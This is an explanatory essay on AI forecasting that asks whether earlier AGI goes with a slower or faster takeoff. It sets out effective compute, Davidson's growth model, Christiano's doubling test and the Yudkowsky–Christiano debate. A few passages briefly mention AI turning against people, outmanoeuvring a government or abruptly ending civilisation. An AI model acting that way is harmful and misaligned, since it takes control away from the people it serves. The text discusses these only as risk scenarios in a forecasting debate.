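# Do short AI timelines imply a slower or a faster takeoff?

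## The two forecasts and the puzzle of how they fit together

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often make two forecasts. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will match human professionals at nearly all intellectual work. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from one stated level of ability to a much higher one, and the second forecast is of how long that period will last. The definitions alone don't link the date to the length. AI could reach the human level in 2028 and need twenty years to go far beyond it, or reach it in 2050 and go far beyond it by the following spring. Many forecasters still believe that the date is evidence about the length, but they disagree about whether an earlier date makes a slower or a faster takeoff more likely.

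### AGI, superintelligence and the dates people give

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also known as human-level AI, is AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. This wording follows Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate. Davidson counts as a cognitive task any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. That covers nearly all office work and some of a plumber's work, such as interpreting what the plumber sees. AGI could be a single program or many narrower systems that together cover all the tasks.

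Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, "far better" means that the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Both terms have unclear boundaries. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that their path enters the cloud and comes out above it, but once inside they cannot tell which step took them in. Ord notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counts as AGI, though his own standard is higher.

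The meaning of a short timeline has also changed. Ord recalls that before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people with short timelines expected AGI in ten to twenty years, while people with long ones didn't expect it within thirty. Now "short" means about five years or less, and "long" often means ten or twenty. Forecasts also depend on the milestone being predicted. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that a large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

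Since then, progress has mostly been faster than forecast. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected slower progress. Company leaders were the main group to expect faster progress than occurred, and they overestimated it only slightly. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts now think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

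A careful timeline forecast gives a range of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is known for short timelines. In the figures that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo's median date for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

The classic definition of takeoff speed, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is the time it takes to go from AGI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gives this definition in an early 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Other writers measure from an earlier point, when AI falls well short of AGI but already has a large effect on the economy or on research. A figure for the length of a takeoff therefore means little unless both its start and end points are given.

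### Where AI progress comes from

Developers train a modern AI system by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust it to fit many examples. This takes compute, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, describes as the chips, data centres and electricity that a lab uses. The lab also needs these chips to serve customers and do research, so it has to divide them between these tasks.

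A developer can put more into training by spending more money on chips, or by buying chips that do more calculations per dollar. It can also use better algorithms, meaning better recipes for training, which reach the same result with fewer calculations. Finding those is the job of researchers. Davidson multiplies the factors together to get what he calls effective compute:

effective compute = spending × calculations per dollar × efficiency of the algorithms

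Suppose a company spends twice as much on a new model as it did on the last one, buys chips that do twice as many calculations per dollar, and uses algorithms that need only a fifth as many calculations for the same result. It does four times as many calculations as before (2 × 2), but its effective compute grows twentyfold (2 × 2 × 5). With the old algorithms, training an equally good model would have taken twenty times as many calculations as the last model did.

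Because the factors multiply, modest growth in each produces fast growth overall. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides from about 2023, Davidson estimated how the largest training runs had grown over the previous decade. Converted from his logarithmic units, spending rose about 3.2-fold a year, calculations per dollar about 1.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about 2.5-fold. Together, these raised effective compute roughly tenfold a year. This simplified measure leaves out training data. It also treats every new idea as a way of reducing the compute that existing methods need, so it misses ideas that make possible what no amount of compute could have achieved before.

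AGI difficulty can also be expressed in effective compute. It means how much research and computing power it takes to build AGI, starting from the knowledge of a fixed date. Davidson chose 2020 and estimated how many calculations would have been enough to train AGI with roughly that year's algorithms. His median guess was 10<sup>36</sup>, though he called the true number highly uncertain. Because the starting date is fixed, each year of research brings AGI nearer without changing AGI difficulty in this sense.

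### AI that does AI research

People expect a takeoff, with AI progress speeding up, because AI research is largely intellectual work and AI can do a growing share of it. If human researchers and ordinary budgets drove all the progress, AI might pass the human level about as fast as it had approached it.

Davidson's slides describe three routes by which better AI leads to still better AI. AI that can do more tasks earns more money, which attracts investment and pays for more compute. It can help engineers design better chips, which makes compute cheaper. It can also help researchers find better algorithms. These routes differ in speed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, points out that a lab can apply an improved algorithm almost immediately, while an improved chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

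Much of the discussion of very fast takeoffs therefore concerns algorithms. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, holds the supply of compute constant and simulates what happens once AI has taken over all AI research. Doubling the algorithms' efficiency then lets the same chips do twice as much research, and the larger AI workforce looks for the next improvement. If each doubling comes sooner than the one before, the result is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms at an accelerating pace without more chips. In a companion study, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Forethought judges this plausible.

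Davidson made a rough estimate of how fast AI could improve after AGI. In 2023, the efficiency of algorithms was doubling about once a year, and he expected AGI to multiply the effort going into algorithm research more than tenfold. If ten times the effort meant ten times the pace, efficiency would double about every five weeks. He guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year.

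But more effort may well produce a less than proportional gain in speed. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and even a vast AI workforce has to share a limited number of chips for its experiments. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI progresses from being able to fully automate AI research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only once more compute is available.

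### Four possible worlds

A date that may be early or late and a climb that may be fast or slow give four combinations. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described them in 2023 as a two-by-two matrix, in a footnote to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Hadshar and Lintz (2023) quote the passage in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. With takeoff running from AGI to superintelligence, the four worlds look something like this:

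| | Fast: superintelligence follows AGI within months | Slow: superintelligence follows AGI only after years |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon:** AGI within about five years | One of today's leading labs builds AGI in a society that has barely adjusted to AI, and superintelligence arrives before most institutions can react. | AGI comes within a few years, but people then live and work alongside it for a long time while factories, power plants and robots catch up. |
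| **Late:** AGI in twenty years or so | After decades of useful but limited AI, AGI appears in a world full of powerful chips and gives way to superintelligence almost at once. | AI spreads through the economy over decades, AGI arrives as one more step in a familiar process, and superintelligence takes years more. |

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds detail to the "soon" and "late" rows. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, the paper forecasts that most governments, and most industries other than software, will have adopted little AI by then, and that an American company will be in the lead. If this doesn't happen until 2045, the paper gives China the same chance of leading as the United States and forecasts that AI will have been part of ordinary economic life for years.

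In the view that Cotra labels slow takeoff, AI research accelerates strongly only once machines can also do the physical work behind AI, but the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable within years. Other people expect no takeoff at all. They think AI that automates research might make technology advance modestly faster, or might only keep it advancing at its old pace.

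### Three claims that seem to conflict

Suppose someone learned for certain that AGI would arrive soon. Whether that person should then expect a fast takeoff or a slow one depends on how much weight to give to three claims, each of which has serious defenders:

- Chips pile up while the world waits for AGI, so if AGI comes late, AI will improve very fast once it is here.
- Useful AI speeds up research before AGI exists, so a slow, gradual climb to AGI gets there earlier.
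- If AGI is easy to build, it will come soon and the takeoff will be fast.

The claims about waiting and about useful early AI both pair an early AGI with a slower takeoff, while the claim about easy AGI pairs it with a faster one. In the December 2025 post presenting its model, the AI Futures Project reported that simulations with shorter timelines also tended to have faster takeoffs, measured from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. In the same post Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, wrote that he was not sure this was correct. Part of him suspected that a late AGI would bring an extremely fast takeoff, because of the "vast amounts of compute that will have piled up by then". Davidson accepts both the claim about useful early AI and the claim about easy AGI, though they seem to conflict. He writes in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* that counting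 the work of pre-AGI systems makes timelines shorter, and in his longer report he finds that an AGI that is easier to develop would bring a faster climb from partial to full automation of cognitive work.

He can accept both, and all three claims can be true together, because each holds something different fixed. Similarly, higher doses of a drug often go with worse health when we compare different patients, because the sickest tend to get the most, yet a higher dose may help any one patient recover faster. The claim about useful early systems compares worlds in which AGI is equally hard to build and only the usefulness of the AI that precedes it varies. The claim about easy AGI compares worlds that start with the same chips, money and knowledge but differ in how hard AGI is to build. The claim about waiting compares the same breakthrough at two dates, with more chips available at the later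 one.

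## The length of a takeoff and the presence of sudden jumps

People use "fast takeoff" to mean three different things. Some mean that takeoff will take little calendar time, some that AI will jump suddenly above its earlier trend, and some that AI will be of little use until AGI is almost here. Many people who expect one of these expect all three, but any one of them can happen without the others.

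A takeoff is fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and continuous or discontinuous depending on whether it contains a jump. It is gradual if weaker AI is already very useful and speeding up research well before AGI, and sudden otherwise.

Older writing often uses "slow" for all of these. The AI researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term "slow takeoff" in 2018, but he was mainly interested in what happens before AGI. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a post from that year, he expects weaker AI to have radically transformed the world by the time AGI arrives, while his opponents imagine AGI arriving in a world that looks much like 2018. In the vocabulary above, he was predicting a gradual takeoff. A later post, *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because readers naturally take "slow" to mean more calendar time, and a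 smooth takeoff might well take less.

### What counts as a jump

The research group AI Impacts measures jumps in years of past progress. Suppose a measure of performance stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the group examined 38 technological trends and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

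Whether a technology made a sudden jump can depend on the measure. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they gave more explosive power per dollar.

Whether progress looks sudden can also depend on the time scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the example of world output over the past 10,000 years, which is continuous in that it roughly fits a single accelerating curve, although the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. AI that improves itself could produce a similar curve. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts points out that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. People living through it might find it hard to distinguish from one.

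### Continuous but fast, discontinuous but slow

Tom Davidson's main measure of takeoff shows how a continuous takeoff can be fast. It is the time from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do 100% of them. "Readily" means that using AI for the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganising work. The end point is almost the same as AGI, but it also requires enough chips to do all the world's cognitive work at once.

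The length of this period depends on how much more effective compute the better AI needs and how quickly effective compute grows. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson considers that the two levels might be close together. Human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and perhaps chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of human tasks. If a model three times as large is enough to close the gap, and developers also train it on three times as much data, training takes about ten times as many calculations (3 × 3 = 9). If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers could close the gap in one year without a sudden breakthrough.

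Davidson's best guess was a much larger gap, a factor of 10,000. He also expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. Crossing his gap would take almost six years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

For a continuous takeoff, he put the chance of getting from 20% to 100% in under a year at about 15%, and in under five years at about 60%. He gave these estimates in 2023, when he thought that existing AI couldn't readily do even 1% of cognitive tasks, and he warned that the probabilities were not robust. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing this work, regretted having called such a takeoff slow. He compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises without sudden steps but which nobody would want to ski down. Alexander suspected that people who build models of AI progress adjust them until the date of AGI looks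 reasonable. He was less worried about the estimate of takeoff length, because modelers had no settled opinion to match.

A discontinuous takeoff, meaning one with a sudden jump, can still be slow. Suppose that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030, when a new training method delivers fifteen years' worth of progress at once and raises the share to 50%. The remaining tasks then prove hard to automate, and AI can't do all of them until 2041, so the takeoff lasts eleven years.

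Davidson gives reasons why the remaining tasks might be so hard. AI can memorise vast amounts of information, never gets bored, and does best where training examples are plentiful and answers are easy to check. These advantages may let it take over many jobs using methods that don't work for the rest. He suggests that machines nowhere near able to do everything have already automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in farming.

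### Christiano's doubling test

Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and fast otherwise.

At 3% annual growth, output takes more than twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano's test therefore depends on whether the economy spends some time growing at an intermediate pace before it grows explosively. He expects this because people usually build a worse version of something before a good one, and because a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as a good one.

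The test mainly measures whether takeoff is gradual, so even a takeoff that counts as slow could feel very quick. For example, growth could stay ordinary until the end of 2030, and output could then double between 2031 and 2034 and again in 2035. The world would go from normal growth to the fastest in its history within five years.

The historical record mostly supports Christiano's prediction. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts found only two apparent cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, which is less certain, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Data for such early periods are sparse. Christiano still gave fast takeoff a chance of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra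 Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's account of a debate on the subject.

His opponent in that debate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In a written exchange with Christiano in 2021, he predicted that world output would stay on its ordinary trend until AI abruptly ended civilisation. He was confident that no four-year doubling of output would come before the first one-year doubling, if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the one-year doubling. He argued that moderately capable AI would have little effect on output because laws and institutions would hold it back. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when approval takes most of the time.

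### What AI can do and what it changes

This disagreement is partly about AI and partly about how people will use it. Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which is the growth in what AI could do, from an impact takeoff, which is the growth in its effect on some part of the world, such as the economy. Christiano's test is about impact, while Davidson's 20%-to-100% measure is about capabilities, because it counts tasks that AI could readily do even if people still do them.

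Davidson thought the capabilities takeoff would probably take about three years. But if AGI reliably did what people wanted, he expected people to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%. Adoption would take longer because businesses are slow to adopt new technology, workers resist losing their jobs, and people would be cautious about letting machines make important decisions.

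However, he was not confident that impact would lag. AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and then release something far better all at once, and very capable AI might persuade regulators to approve it quickly. He also expected AI research to avoid the usual delays, since AI companies can use new systems in their own work with few outside obstacles. If AI turned against people, its impact could grow faster than its capabilities, because it would no longer depend on people deploying it.

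Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that gross domestic product (GDP) is a poor measure of takeoff. He cares most about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster economic growth and a loss of control would both result from advances in AI, but each might require different abilities and take a different amount of time to follow once AI has them. For example, an early AGI that cost $10,000 per hour of thinking would replace few workers but might still be able to outmanoeuvre a government.

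Kokotajlo supported this with the history of European empires. By 1700, before world output began to grow much faster, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. Christiano replied that growth was already unusually fast by then, especially in the conquering countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by about 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his view less than he had thought.

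Christiano's best reply is that companies will be able to develop and release AI products much faster than earlier technologies, so each generation could speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one replaces it. Faster growth in world output would then give some warning. This answers Kokotajlo only if customers and regulators can move nearly as fast as the developers. If they can't, GDP may grow at an ordinary rate while AI becomes very dangerous.

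Another problem is that economists measure output using a basket of goods, so a huge difference in what AI can do can make only a small difference to the total. Suppose that AI makes half of the basket, by value, ten times cheaper and doesn't change the price of the other half. The basket now costs 55% of what it did. If AI makes the same half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50% of what it did.

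In her early 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robots. She counts how many years of progress, at the past pace of human researchers, the world makes in one calendar year. This avoids some complications of economic output, but it still measures impact and would show little while AI was improving only its own software.

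### One trajectory on every measure

A hypothetical scenario shows how much the choice of measure matters. In it, AI can readily do 20% of the tasks in AI research at the start of 2028 and 20% of all cognitive tasks at the start of 2030. It can do all of AI research at the start of 2037, and it reaches AGI at the start of 2038, with enough chips to do all the world's cognitive work. Superintelligence follows in July 2038. No single advance equals more than two years of earlier progress.

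In one scenario, businesses and governments adopt AI slowly. World output grows by 3% a year through 2033 and by 5% a year from 2034 to 2038. It then doubles during 2039, as superintelligent AI takes over much of industry. By Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow only if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Before 2039, output grows by at most about 22% in any four years, so this takeoff is fast.

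Now suppose that AI develops the same abilities on the same dates but people adopt it sooner. Output grows by 20% a year from 2034 to 2037, which slightly more than doubles it, and the first one-year doubling still comes in 2039. The earlier adoption alone makes takeoff slow on Christiano's test.

| Measure | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks | 2030 to 2038 | Eight years: slow |
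| 20% to 100% of AI research tasks | 2028 to 2037 | Nine years: slow |
| AGI to superintelligence | January to July 2038 | Six months: fast |
| Christiano's test, slow adoption | No four-year doubling before 2039 | Fast |
| Christiano's test, quick adoption | Output doubles from 2034 to 2037 | Slow |
| Largest jump | Two years of earlier progress | No substantial discontinuity |

Even the six months from AGI to superintelligence would be a moderate takeoff in Nick Bostrom's original categories. He defined a fast takeoff as taking minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. By that standard, nearly every takeoff that people now argue about is moderate.

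### How the start point changes the answer

Whether early AGI seems to go with a slow or a fast takeoff can also depend on the start point. Compare the trajectory above with a second invented world, in which AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2042, AGI arrives in 2045 and superintelligence arrives in 2049. The world with earlier AGI has the slower takeoff if we measure from the 20% level to AGI (eight years against three), but the faster one if we measure from AGI to superintelligence (six months against four years).

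Changing the definition of AGI can link a shorter timeline to a slower takeoff even when the expected events are exactly the same. Suppose that in the first trajectory AI can do 80% of cognitive tasks by the start of 2035, and some people call that AGI. Their timeline is three years shorter than everyone else's, and their takeoff to superintelligence lasts three and a half years instead of six months. Cotra thinks this happens in practice. She writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to have a milder version in mind, which makes them seem to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

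Davidson's odds also depend on the starting point. Allowing for jumps, and assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of all cognitive tasks to 100% in under a year, and a 50% chance that it would do so in under three. When he counted only the tasks in AI research, the chances fell to 10% and 30%. He expected AI to take over research sooner than most other work, so by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it would already be speeding up its own development. Measuring from 20% of research tasks instead includes more of the slower period before that speedup.

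The claims about useful early AI and about waiting also mostly concern different periods. Useful early AI affects how long the world takes to reach AGI, while a stockpile of chips matters most once AGI exists and can run on them. Taking a long time to reach AGI is therefore weak evidence against a very fast transition from AGI to superintelligence.

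## Why a gradual takeoff can bring AGI earlier

A gradual takeoff sounds as if it ought to bring AGI later. The argument that it does the opposite has four steps, with takeoff running from the first AI that notably speeds up AI research to AGI:

1. Building AGI takes a certain amount of research, and the amount is the same however the takeoff goes.
2. In a gradual takeoff, useful AI arrives long before AGI. In a sudden one, it arrives only shortly before.
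3. Useful AI speeds up research, both by doing some of the work and by attracting money.
4. Researchers therefore finish the work sooner in a gradual takeoff, and AGI comes earlier.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's review of Tom Davidson's work, gives the example of a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI, followed by systems that do 2%, 5% or 50%. AGI, by definition, could do all of it. The system that does 50% contributes a great deal to creating AGI if it exists for several years beforehand, but almost nothing if it appears only a few weeks before.

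### From earlier impact to earlier AGI

The argument developed from Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He observed that both sides of the takeoff debate mostly agree about what a superintelligence could do, but disagree about the AI that comes before it. He expected this earlier AI to be powerful, so AI would have a large impact sooner in what he called a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

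Christiano's reasoning was partly commercial. Suppose a company can raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to build the weaker system as soon as they can.

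Christiano's claim was about the date of AI's impact, but a later forum post, *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, applied the idea to the date of AGI itself. The post listed several ways useful AI brings AGI closer: it speeds up research directly, attracts funding, talent and compute, and replaces workers in other jobs, some of whom can then work on AI.

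The post was originally titled "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines". A reader pointed out that one person could coherently expect a sudden takeoff next week while another expected a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. They would disagree about how hard AGI is to build, and the argument only works if that difficulty is held fixed. The author agreed and added this condition to the title.

### Twenty years of research in thirteen

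Suppose AGI takes 20 units of research, where one unit is what human researchers do in a year without help from AI. If AI doesn't help them before AGI arrives, they need 20 years.

Now suppose that AI becomes useful after 8 years. It then speeds research up to twice the normal pace for 4 years and four times the normal pace for 1 year. Researchers complete 8 units in the first 8 years, 8 in the next 4 and 4 in the final year. That makes 20 units, so AGI arrives after 13 years.

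The forum post illustrates the same idea with a graph of the pace of research against time, where the area under the line is the total research done. This area has to reach the same size in both worlds before AGI arrives, so AGI comes later in the world where the line stays low.

Whether the argument matters in practice depends on how much AI speeds up research, and for how long before AGI. In the example, AI helps for 5 years, during which research averages 2.4 times its normal pace and completes 12 units of work. That work would have taken 12 years at the normal pace, so AGI comes 7 years earlier than it would have without AI's help. If AI had raised the pace by only 10% over the same 5 years, AGI would have come just six months earlier.

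### How Davidson's model works

Davidson built a growth model that puts numbers on these quantities. He started from Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Bio Anchors began with a range of guesses about how many calculations it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. It then assumed that better algorithms would steadily lower this requirement while training runs steadily grew, and that AGI would arrive once training runs were large enough to meet it.

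Davidson made two large changes. He let progress in algorithms and chips depend on how much people spend on research, and he let AI do some of that research before AGI exists. The model then runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies spend money on training runs and on research into algorithms and chips. Effective compute grows, although each further improvement takes more research than the last.
2. The effective compute in the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do.
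3. AI takes over those tasks, provided there are enough chips to run it, and people move to the tasks that remain. Some of the tasks are part of AI research and chip design, so both go faster.
4. Once AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, investors wake up to its value, and spending rises more quickly.
5. The cycle repeats until a training run is large enough for AGI.

The second of these steps needs an estimate of how hard it is to automate each share of the economy. Davidson's factor of 10,000 between the 20% level and AGI is his measure of the difficulty gap, which is how much harder AGI is to build than the first AI that notably speeds up AI research. A formula then spaces out the other levels in proportion to the gap, with these results:

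| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Calculations to train it with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10% | about 1.4 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 20% | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 50% | about 5 × 10<sup>33</sup> |
| 100% | 10<sup>36</sup> |

With Davidson's best guesses from 2023, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks by about 2036 and all of them by about 2040.

He also estimated how much AI would be speeding up AI research by the time it could do 20% of all cognitive tasks. He expected research to go about 1.3 times as fast if AI could also do 20% of the tasks in AI research, and about 1.8 times as fast if it could do 40% of them. A rough calculation gives numbers of this size. When AI takes over a fifth of the work at little cost, the people who did that work can move to the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets 25% more people.

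AI helps more as it takes over more tasks. In Davidson's simulations, AI goes from 20% of tasks to 100% about two and a half times as fast as it would without this help.

Partial automation would also give investors good reason to spend far more on AI research. World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and roughly half of it went to workers, so automating 20% of their work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. By his estimates, the world was then spending only about $20 billion a year on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research. Davidson warned that the extra money might not speed up progress much at first, because new researchers can take years to become useful, large teams duplicate one another's work, and chip production is hard to expand quickly.

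### Two years of takeoff for three years of waiting

Davidson used the model to test what happens when AGI difficulty stays the same and only the difficulty gap changes. Widening the gap makes AI that can do 20% of tasks easier to build, so it arrives earlier, has longer to help, and brings AGI forward. He found that narrowing the gap enough to cut the time from 20% to 100% by two years delays AGI by about three years.

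The 20% level must then come five years later, which is the delay to AGI plus the time cut from the climb. A simplified example gives the same numbers. AGI again takes 20 units of research, and researchers complete one unit a year until AI becomes useful and 2.5 units a year afterwards.

| | More gradual | More sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Research done when useful AI arrives | 10 units | 15 units |
| Date of useful AI | Year 10 | Year 15 |
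| Time from useful AI to AGI | 4 years | 2 years |
| Date of AGI | Year 14 | Year 17 |

In the more sudden world, researchers do five more units at the slow pace, which takes five years instead of two. This three-year delay depends on how much Davidson expected AI and rising investment to speed up research. If researchers did only 1.5 units a year after AI became useful, a takeoff two years shorter would delay AGI by only one year.

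People find this result hard to keep in mind. A reviewer of Davidson's longer report complained in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the link between a smaller gap and later AGI is counter-intuitive and keeps coming up, and advised him to flag it every time.

The reviewer objected more seriously to the evidence for the size of the gap, probably the model's most important input. Some of Davidson's evidence came from how AI's skill within one field, such as Go, improves with compute. The reviewer doubted that this reveals much about the distance between the easiest and hardest useful work. AI has already passed the best humans at some tasks while barely starting on others. Comparisons between different kinds of tasks suggested to the reviewer that the gap was at least 10,000-fold and might exceed 10<sup>8</sup>. In Davidson's model, a gap that wide would slow takeoff and, for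 the same AGI difficulty, bring AGI earlier.

The formula behind the table of thresholds links them all, so widening the gap also makes the 5% level even easier to reach compared with the 20% level. Investors then react sooner, which accounts for some of the effect on AGI's date. But the gap could also widen on its own, because the last tasks could be very far from the 20% level without the first tasks being any easier than people thought.

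Whatever makes a takeoff slow may also make early AI less helpful. Perhaps the climb from 20% to 100% is long because AI is hard to fit into existing work. That would also limit how much AI can help researchers, who would still have to do the bottleneck steps themselves. In Davidson's model, takeoff becomes slower and AGI comes later if one widens the gap from 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>7</sup>, makes AI a poorer substitute for human researchers, and removes the option of running a weaker system for longer to get more out of it, even though AGI difficulty hasn't changed.

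The two-for-three trade is the effect of a wider gap when everything else stays the same, so we can't conclude from it that worlds with slow takeoffs generally get AGI sooner, even if we compare only worlds where AGI is equally hard to build.

### What stays the same in the comparison

Most objections to the argument are about what it holds fixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised one in a line-by-line response to Christiano's essay in 2021. He called it disingenuous to say that a slow takeoff brings a larger impact sooner. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later from now. They expect them earlier only relative to when superintelligence comes within reach, and when they expect that to happen depends on how they think intelligence improves with more resources. In the graph that Yudkowsky thought correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast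 one peaks, but reaches the top later.

Yudkowsky was comparing the complete views of people who expect a sudden takeoff with those of people who expect a slow one. The first group often also thinks that AGI needs less work, so they expect it sooner overall. This is compatible with the argument, which assumes AGI is equally difficult under both kinds of takeoff. But his complaint about the phrasing is fair, because someone who hears that slow takeoff means faster progress could easily conclude that believers in slow takeoff have the shorter timelines, and in Yudkowsky's experience they don't.

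Stefan Schubert made a similar point in the comments on the forum post. If a sudden takeoff produced AGI tomorrow, no gradual takeoff could produce it as soon, so in this case a gradual takeoff seems to imply a longer timeline. The reply was that Schubert had described two different levels of AGI difficulty. People must already know enough to build AGI if it can arrive tomorrow, but they don't yet know enough if a gradual takeoff still lies ahead.

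The reply works, but it shows that the argument can't rule out a very early and very sudden AGI. If AGI requires almost no further research, there is no room for a gradual takeoff, so there is no gradual case to compare with a sudden one. Anyone who thinks we might be in this situation should give some weight to extremely short timelines with a sudden takeoff, whatever the arithmetic implies if AGI is harder to build.

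Another commenter got the opposite result by starting from a fixed date for weaker AI. Suppose we expect AI halfway to AGI in year 20, whether the takeoff is sudden or gradual. In the sudden case, AGI arrives at almost the same time. In the gradual case, it takes another ten years, until year 30. But a gradual takeoff also includes still weaker AI that speeds up research, so we move the halfway AI to year 10 and AGI to year 25. AGI still arrives five years later than in the sudden case.

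The numbers are invented, but the logic is sound. The two arguments differ in their starting guess. The original argument begins with the same AGI date in both worlds and then moves it earlier in the gradual one, while the commenter begins with the same date for the halfway AI. If "halfway" means that half of the research is done, the sudden world in this example finishes the second half instantly, which conflicts with the idea that AGI takes a fixed amount of research. If it only means that the AI is about half as capable, there is no conflict, but the gradual world then needs more research after the halfway point, so its AGI is harder to build.

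Given this objection, the argument applies when someone is confident about how much work AGI needs but unsure when AI will start to help. They should expect a gradual takeoff to bring AGI earlier. If they are instead confident about when AI will start to help but unsure how much work will remain, they should expect a longer takeoff to bring AGI later.

One commenter noted that the money useful AI attracts in a gradual takeoff won't bring AGI any sooner if investment is already saturated, meaning that developers in the sudden world already have all the resources they can use. Investors might invest heavily in AI long before it earns much because they expect AGI to be valuable. Early products would then attract little extra investment.

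Complete saturation would be a demanding condition, though. A company may be unable to use more money because it has already hired every qualified researcher, and AI that can do research would ease that shortage. The argument fails entirely only if extra research labour would also be useless, perhaps because every project was waiting for chips to finish its experiments.

Useful AI could also earn little money even in a gradual takeoff. Companies need time to turn a research system into a product, and customers need time to learn how to use it. If better systems are always a few months away, a lab may decide the current one isn't worth selling. Investors would then have less revenue on which to base their decisions, although the lab could still use the system in its own research.

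For any given difficulty of building AGI, faster progress beforehand means AGI arrives earlier. One reader suggested this version of the argument as one nobody could dispute, and another agreed but found it almost trivial. The interesting claim is that weaker AI does speed up progress, and by 2026 there was some evidence about that.

### Is AI speeding up research yet?

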